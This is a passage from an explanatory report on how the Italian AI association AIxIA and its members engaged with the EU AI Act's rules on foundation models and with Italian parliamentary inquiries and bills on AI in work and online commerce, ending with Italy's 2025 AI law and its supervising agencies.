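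This is a good answer to the fear that voluntary ethics would replace law, but a weaker one to the complaint that the principles are vague, because most of them have stayed voluntary. Fabris (2025), in *Il contenuto dell'AI Act riprende i principî etici più importanti*, points out that the seven requirements appear in the final Act as "non-binding" principles. A company that neglects "societal wellbeing" therefore breaks the law only if its conduct also violates a specific article. In the Italian text, Fabris counted the noun "ethics" twice and the adjective eight times, against 36 uses of "prohibit" and related words. In his view, the HLEG asked under what conditions people can trust AI, while the legislators asked what harm it might do.

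### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, but a foundation model has many uses. The same language model can help write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. The European Parliament therefore added duties for the developers of such models in its June 2023 position.

France, Germany and Italy resisted in the final negotiations that autumn. In a joint paper in November 2023, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities, limits and testing. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes. The three governments argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI rather than the technology itself. They also wanted to protect European developers, including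 Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg.

The open letter followed on 26 November. Its signatories asked the Italian government to "continue" working for an AI Act with clear rules on generative models, a diplomatic word given the position Italy had just taken. They did not mention the joint paper but rejected its two main instruments, codes of conduct and model cards.

AIxIA and eight other organisations signed the letter. The others included the ethics society SIpEIA, associations for computer vision and computational linguistics, and FAIR, the foundation behind a large publicly funded AI research programme. The first two individual signatories were Fosca Giannotti and Dino Pedreschi, who both work in Pisa and belong to FAIR's scientific committee. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the world's best-known AI researchers, also signed. Raja Chatila, a former member of the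 HLEG, signed too, but none of the HLEG's four Italian members did.

Many people from AIxIA signed the letter in their own names, including its two vice-presidents at the time, Davide Bacciu and Chiara Ghidini, and its former president Poccianti. Greco, then president, is not on the list of individuals. Lisi of BEWARE signed, as did Semeraro and Ruggieri of XAI.it.

The letter was a change of emphasis for Poccianti and Semeraro, who had warned against a proliferation of laws in their 2021 book. The two positions are compatible if they were worried about the number of laws and not about law itself. The signatories wanted lean but certain regulation, and AIxIA's representatives later asked parliament to avoid national rules that overlap with EU law (Greco, Orlandini and Poccianti, 2025, *Audizione AIxIA sulla Proposta di Legge Nr. 1940*).

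### The argument of the letter

The signatories began with the defects of generative models, which they considered a recent and partly immature technology. Developers do not disclose what data they used or where it came from. The models contain biases and make unpredictable errors, people can easily use them to produce disinformation, and the models' answers and mistakes are hard to explain. Since companies adapt the same few models for schools, hospitals, factories and public offices, a defect in one model can spread to many products.

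A handful of large companies, most of them outside Europe, develop the models. The European firms that build products on these models are often small and, according to the signatories, have no control over the models, so they cannot repair these defects. If the AI Act applied only to finished products, these firms would be solely responsible for complying with it and would have to guarantee qualities that they cannot influence.

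Suppose a twenty-person company in Bologna sells software that ranks job applicants using an American developer's language model. Managing workers is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the company has to show, among other things, that its system is accurate and that it has looked for bias. It can compare the rankings of men and women with a tool like BRIO's. If women rank lower for no good reason, it can rewrite its instructions to the model, add a correction or look for another supplier, so "no control at all" is an exaggeration. But the company cannot examine the training data or retrain the model, and it has to repeat its tests whenever the developer releases a new version.

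The developer could find the cause once for every customer. This is the strongest argument for upstream rules. Even an honest developer has little reason to pay for tests and documentation that mainly benefit other companies.

The signatories concluded that such rules would protect European industry rather than hold it back, because part of the responsibility would move to the companies that make and sell the models. They argued that voluntary codes and model cards could not achieve this, since nobody can punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise. They added that experience had amply shown the weakness of such measures, but gave no example. They also did not address the governments' offer to consider sanctions later, although a small firm would have had to bear the full burden in the meantime.

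### The case against upstream rules

The three governments had a serious argument about costs. Documentation, testing and legal advice cost a company with a few hundred employees a much larger share of its revenue than they cost Google. Applying the same rules to everyone could therefore strengthen the American companies the rules were meant to restrain, and leave Europe with fewer models of its own. The signatories largely avoided this problem by treating European industry as the firms that use foundation models, but the new duties would fall on Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which are European companies that develop them. Neither the letter nor the governments' main argument used an estimate of what the rules would cost or save.

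One remedy is to make the duties grow with the size or power of the model, so that small developers have less to do. Foreign developers would also have to follow the rules for any model they offer in the EU, so that European companies would not face stricter rules in their home market than their competitors do.

The governments were also right that much of the risk depends on the application. The developer of a general model cannot foresee every use, and the company in Bologna knows far more about hiring than its supplier does. But this is more a reason to divide the work between them than to leave developers out. The developer has information about the model's training data, test results and known weaknesses, which the company needs to judge whether the model is fit for ranking applicants. The company could try to obtain this information by contract, but a firm of twenty people has little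 bargaining power against one of the largest companies in the world.

### The rules on general-purpose models

Negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models on 8 December 2023, twelve days after the letter. There is no evidence that the letter influenced them. Parliament had been demanding such rules since June, and companies, governments and civil society groups had all lobbied in the meantime.

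The duties have applied in two tiers since August 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Those who release their models under a free and open licence are exempt from the last two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

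The second tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning they are so capable that their failure or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The two tiers partly address the objection about small developers, because the most expensive duties fall on the makers of the most powerful models.

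The final rules answer the signatories' concerns to different degrees:

| Concern in the letter | Final rule | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secret training data | Public summary of the training content | The data themselves can stay secret |
| Small firms answer for models they do not control | Developers must inform them about a model's abilities and limits | The firms still cannot change the model |
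| Bias and invented facts | Testing and risk reduction for models with systemic risk | Everyday errors may not count as systemic |
| Answers that are hard to explain | Technical documentation | Developers need not explain individual answers |
| Voluntary codes without sanctions | Binding duties, backed by fines | The details are partly in a voluntary code |

The voluntary code in the last row is the July 2025 code of practice, on which Scantamburlo's working group advised. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those who do not sign must show compliance in another way. The EU thus kept the governments' idea of a code but attached it to legal duties, as the letter's signatories had wanted.

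Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the Commission announced two groups of outside experts to support this work: a Scientific Panel of 60 experts to advise on general-purpose models and their systemic risks, and an Advisory Forum of 174 members from academia, civil society and industry. Members serve for two years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The forum's members were chosen from more than 700 applicants, according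 to the Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). They include Gatti, who signed the 2023 letter and co-organised AIxIA's SPIRIT workshop.

The rules give the company in Bologna a right to information. It can expect its supplier to document what the model can do and where it tends to fail, and it can complain to the authorities if the supplier refuses. But it cannot make the developer retrain a model that ranks women lower, and it remains responsible for the software it sells.

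## AIxIA's advice to the Italian parliament on work and online commerce

Eleven days before the open letter on foundation models, AIxIA's representatives spoke to the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament. The committee was holding an inquiry into AI and work, especially generative AI. AIxIA's board sent a written submission in February 2024. A year later, three of the association's officers advised another committee on a bill about AI in online commerce. The written submission and the advice on the bill are the fullest statements of AIxIA's own views on policy.

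### The diagnosis of 2024

The board of AIxIA began by warning against confident forecasts, noting that Nokia and Kodak once seemed indestructible and that many people expected the metaverse to spread very quickly. It was surer about which workers are exposed to AI. Earlier technological changes mostly hit the least educated, but AI also competes with office staff and even programmers, whose jobs had seemed safe until a few years before.

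The board was less consistent about the number of jobs. In one passage it reported that several studies predicted a net loss of employment, but did not name them. In its closing remarks it called the research since 2013 inconclusive, because some studies predict heavy losses and others predict a richer economy after a period of adjustment.

The second description fits what the committee heard from others. According to the Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025), the consultancy Accenture expected about 2.5 million new jobs within ten years. Assocontact, which represents call centres, feared that at least 30% of its workforce would become redundant. Both had interests at stake, since Accenture sells AI projects and Assocontact was asking for public support.

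By September 2025, too few Italian companies had invested in AI to test such forecasts. In the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025), the record of the final debate on Italy's AI law, Senator Susanna Camusso cited figures from CNEL, a public advisory council on the economy and labour. Of companies with more than ten employees, 4.7% were investing in AI and about another 19.5% planned to within two years. The share planning to invest was 60.5% among companies with more than 250 employees and 16.9% among those with up to 50. The figures do not measure jobs, and they probably miss employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative.

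Camusso added that employment was growing among people over fifty, while the job market for the young was less lively. Camusso used these figures to argue for training older workers and did not blame AI for them. An ageing population and later retirement would produce this pattern, as might an early effect of AI on junior posts.

The board also warned that companies were under pressure to sell immature tools, and thought the publicity around ChatGPT had raised expectations far beyond what language models could do. That judgement about the models has held up poorly, and less well than the remark about programmers. In late 2026 language models carry out long programming tasks on their own and have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The worry about immature products still applies, because a company can release even a very capable system before anyone has tested it properly.

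### Three proposals and a database

The board first proposed strengthening education and public research. Employers' demands can change faster than a school or degree course, so the board wanted students to learn the foundations of computer science and AI, which would help them master new tools later. A census of AI degrees by AIxIA and CINI, a consortium of Italian universities, had shown that many departments, including some outside science and engineering, were already working on this. The board also wanted more funding for public research, which would benefit AIxIA's own members, so that the technology would not be left to a "digital oligarchy" of companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta.

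The second proposal was a competence centre on fair and safe AI, with branches across the country, to serve small companies, craftspeople and their trade associations. For example, a joinery with eight employees might be offered AI scheduling software but have nobody who can judge the supplier's claims, and a consultant may cost more than the software. The centre could explain the technology, suggest other suppliers and help plan its use. CNEL's figures on small and large companies suggest a need for this help, but the board did not give a budget or explain how the centre would judge whether a system is fair.

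Third, the board wanted parliament to base its policies on public data about the labour market, and not only on the surveys that private companies publish. It recommended a European database of online job advertisements, which the University of Milano-Bicocca coordinates with money from Eurostat and Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training. Software collects advertisements every day, assigns each to an occupation and extracts the skills the employer wants, using ESCO, the EU's multilingual classification of skills and occupations. The board gave these figures:

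| Feature | Size |
|---|---|
| Websites | More than 500 |
| Advertisements per year | About 50 million, in 28 languages |
| Countries | The 27 EU members and one other |
| Distinct advertisements in Italy | About 3.5 million |
| Occupations | More than 500 |
| Skills | About 12,000 |
| First year of data | 2019 |

If a company in Brescia advertises for an accountant who can check the output of an AI system, the database records the occupation, the place and the skill. From a few thousand such advertisements, an analyst can see whether accountants need new skills, in which regions and how quickly. Training programmes could then respond within months instead of waiting for official statistics, which often arrive much later.

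Advertisements only show what employers are looking for, so they don't record when a publisher stops giving work to freelance translators. The database also misses small companies that hire through acquaintances, and an employer may ask for "AI skills" because they are fashionable. It is therefore better for identifying skills in demand than for counting jobs lost to AI, for which parliament would need employment records. The board thanked Fabio Mercorio of Milano-Bicocca for comments on the text, so the university that runs the project had some input into the recommendation.

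### The committee's conclusions

The labour committee approved its final report on 19 March 2025. It had heard dozens of witnesses, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the trade unions, and Fosca Giannotti and Dino Pedreschi, who had signed the 2023 letter. The Camera dei deputati summarises AIxIA's evidence in one paragraph on education, competence centres, public research and the exposure of educated workers.

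The committee's conclusions match AIxIA's advice on several matters. They put training first and call for more investment in research and help for small companies. Many witnesses had asked for these things, so AIxIA's influence is impossible to isolate. The conclusions do not mention the competence centre or the database, but they take up a proposal by Adra, a European association for AI, data and robotics, to give subsidies only to companies that train their staff.

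The committee went well beyond AIxIA on workers' rights. It discussed surveillance at work and suggested looking into rules that would let workers and their organisations know what an employer's AI systems are for and how they operate. AIxIA's board did not discuss surveillance or the role of unions, and it mentioned discrimination against workers only in a passage quoted from an EU report. Its main ethical concern was that AI should benefit the whole country instead of bringing profit to a few. But a worker can lose out even when the country gains, for instance if software assigns them the worst shifts and nobody can explain why.

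### Bill 1940, article by article

Emma Pavanelli, a deputy of the opposition Five Star Movement, sponsored bill 1940 on the use of AI in online commerce. AIxIA gave its views to the Chamber's committee on economic activities on 12 February 2025. According to the text, Greco (then president), Orlandini (then coordinator of the scientific board) and Poccianti (a board member) spoke on behalf of the whole association.

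Greco and colleagues objected to a law covering a single sector. They wanted a law that also covered research, training, attracting talented people back from abroad, finance for companies, and crimes such as the misuse of AI-generated content. They said it should be updated continually and avoid overlaps with the AI Act, since extra duties would burden small and medium-sized companies most.

AIxIA asked for the definitions in Article 2 to be as close as possible to the EU's. Otherwise, a company's software might count as AI under one law but not the other.

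Article 3 would have made companies publish detailed information about their algorithms, including how the algorithms reach decisions, what data they use and how they have been tested. AIxIA supported transparency in principle but called this duty excessive, because some models' decisions are hard to explain and publishing the details would burden small companies without really helping users. The AI Act also adjusts transparency requirements to risk, and AIxIA considered online commerce a non-critical sector.

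The point about unexplainable models applies to only part of the duty. A shop may be unable to explain why its model recommended a particular lamp, but it can still describe the training data and publish the test results. The High-Level Expert Group had recommended such measures for "black box" systems. Online commerce can also involve high-risk uses of AI. If a shop uses AI to decide which customers can pay in instalments, it may be assessing their creditworthiness, which the AI Act treats as high-risk.

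A week earlier, Confesercenti, an association of small retailers, had asked the same committee for more disclosure. Its *Osservazioni in relazione al disegno di legge* (2025) called for platforms to reveal how their algorithms set prices, recommend products and determine which ones customers see, with regular audits. It reported that Italy had lost more than 52,000 retail businesses between 2019 and 2023, and that large companies, mostly foreign multinationals, accounted for more than 70% of online sales.

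Both associations appealed to the interests of small businesses. AIxIA was concerned about small companies that run an algorithm and would have to document it, and Confesercenti about shops that depend on a large platform's algorithm. A duty limited to large platforms would meet both concerns. EU law already requires some of this disclosure. Since 2020, platforms have had to tell sellers the main factors behind their rankings. AIxIA could have cited this rule in its case against further national duties, but did not mention it.

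AIxIA's remaining comments were more favorable. It welcomed the innovation fund in Article 7 and suggested involving the research ministry and the government's department for digital transformation. Under Article 6, the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) would supervise AI in online commerce. AIxIA thought they were a good choice because security will become central to AI and AgID knows the public administration. It suggested adding scientific committees of professors and leading researchers, and again objected that covering only one sector was too narrow.

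### The dates and penalties of the AI Act

To show that supervision was urgent, AIxIA told the committee that a second phase of the AI Act had begun on 2 February 2025. It said this phase introduced penalties for developers whose systems did not meet the requirements for high-risk uses. Authorities could impose these penalties only from 2 August, the deadline for member states to name their supervisors.

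The August date is correct, but the account of February is not. In February, bans on certain practices took effect, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, along with a duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Under the timetable in force at the time, most high-risk systems had to meet their requirements from August 2026, and AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. From August 2025, authorities could therefore fine a company for a banned practice, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, but they could not yet fine it for a high-risk system that did not meet its requirements.

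The mistake barely weakens AIxIA's argument, because Italy did need supervisors by August, but it could have misled a deputy about what companies already had to do. The labour committee's report also simplified the timetable, giving August 2027 as the starting date for all high-risk systems.

### Who answers for discrimination?

Article 5 of the bill dealt with discrimination and ethical assessment. AIxIA replied that responsibility for bias cannot be reduced to a technical requirement. Greco and colleagues called discrimination a problem of society, not of computer systems, and thought engineers could not be asked to prevent what society itself produces and spreads. They said technicians should analyse and reduce the problem, but the wider society and culture should guarantee that there is no discrimination. They added that responsibility lies in how people design and use services, not in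 AI itself.

How far this is right depends on where a bias comes from. An online shop could run into any of these causes:

| Cause | Example | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in society | One group earns less and misses more instalments | Government, employers, schools |
| Gaps in the data | The records contain few customers over 70, so predictions about them are poor | Whoever collects the data |
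| A badly chosen goal | A ranking by past clicks favours sellers who were already at the top | Designers and managers |
| Careless use | Staff use a model for discounts to decide who gets credit | The shop |

AIxIA's claim fits the first row, since engineers cannot close a wage gap. The people who build or run the system can address the other causes by collecting more data, choosing another goal or forbidding uses for which nobody has tested the model.

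Even in the first row, the shop can still give less weight to past payments, offer smaller instalments or accept a somewhat higher loss. A landlord who turns away foreigners cannot defend himself by saying that prejudice is widespread, and a company that automates such refusals should not have that defence either.

AIxIA is therefore most plausibly distinguishing a guarantee from a duty of care. Engineers cannot guarantee a result free of discrimination, but the law can require them to look for bias, reduce it where possible and report what remains. Tools like BRIO's detector help them look for bias. This reading also fits AIxIA's last sentence on the subject, since engineers take part in design. But the claim that discrimination does not concern computer systems is too broad, and a company could easily quote it as an excuse.

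The AI Act already addresses part of the problem through technical duties, requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias and take measures against it. In a committee debate on 28 May 2025, recorded by the Camera dei deputati (2025), the deputy Giulia Pastorella pointed out that the Act even lets developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias. AIxIA wanted Italy to follow the Act closely, so it could hardly reject these duties altogether.

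The debate concerned an amendment to define "AI bias" in Italy's general AI law. A version proposed in the Senate defined the term as systems that "systematically and unjustifiably" produce worse results for members of particular social groups. The word "unjustifiably" supports AIxIA's point that bias is more than a technical matter. Deputy Christian Di Sanzo gave the example of software that compares job applicants' CVs. Government undersecretary Alessio Butti opposed the amendment because the AI Act has no such definition, but he agreed that data quality needs attention at the source. The committees rejected the amendment.

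### The general AI law and its supervisors

There is no evidence that parliament ever voted on bill 1940 as a whole. At the same meeting in May 2025, Pavanelli supported an amendment to the general law that drew partly on a bill of hers, evidently bill 1940. According to AssoSoftware's *Emendamenti Ddl IA AC 2316 28.05* (2025), it would have defined online commerce as the automated sale of goods and services over electronic networks. Pavanelli argued that businesses in the sector wanted specific rules and that online shoppers' personal data were at risk every day. The committees rejected this amendment too.

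It is uncertain whether AIxIA also gave its views on the general law, known in the Chamber as bill 2316. The committees' hearings on that bill included four trade union confederations and the company Cyber Guru, among others (Camera dei deputati, 2025). AIxIA's comments on bill 1940 show what kind of law it wanted, but they don't state a position on bill 2316.

The Senate gave final approval to *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) on 17 September 2025, and the law took effect on 10 October. It comes close to AIxIA's wishes in several respects. It covers many fields, including health, work, justice and public administration. According to the text printed by the Senato della Repubblica, it also creates no duties beyond those of the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models.

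Article 20 makes AgID and ACN the national authorities for AI. AgID promotes the technology and oversees the bodies that check whether systems comply with the rules. ACN supervises the market and can conduct inspections and impose penalties. The data protection authority and the communications regulator keep their existing powers. Italy named its supervisors about ten weeks after the EU deadline. The government had already chosen the two agencies in the bill it sent to parliament in 2024, so AIxIA was supporting an existing plan when it praised them in February 2025.

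Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, argued that an independent authority should oversee AI instead of a government agency, and that splitting the powers would cause confusion. Public offices use AI, for instance to process applications for benefits, and may be reluctant to let another arm of the government expose their mistakes. AgID also has to promote AI while overseeing those who inspect it. But the two agencies already had technical staff, and setting up a new authority would have taken time when Italy was already late.

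AIxIA did not discuss independence. Its proposed scientific committees would have added expertise, and outside professors might have spoken more freely than civil servants. But an advisory committee cannot open an investigation if the agency prefers not to.

The government has since filled in the details by decree. In June 2026, the journalist Federica Meta reported in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* that the cabinet had kept AgID and ACN at the centre of the system. Fragala, in *Italy's AI framework*, describes a decree of 9 September that regulates police use of AI, adds criminal penalties and extends companies' liability. AIxIA had asked for clearer criminal law, though only in general terms. According to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a further decree adapting Italian law to the AI Act took effect on 23 October 2026.
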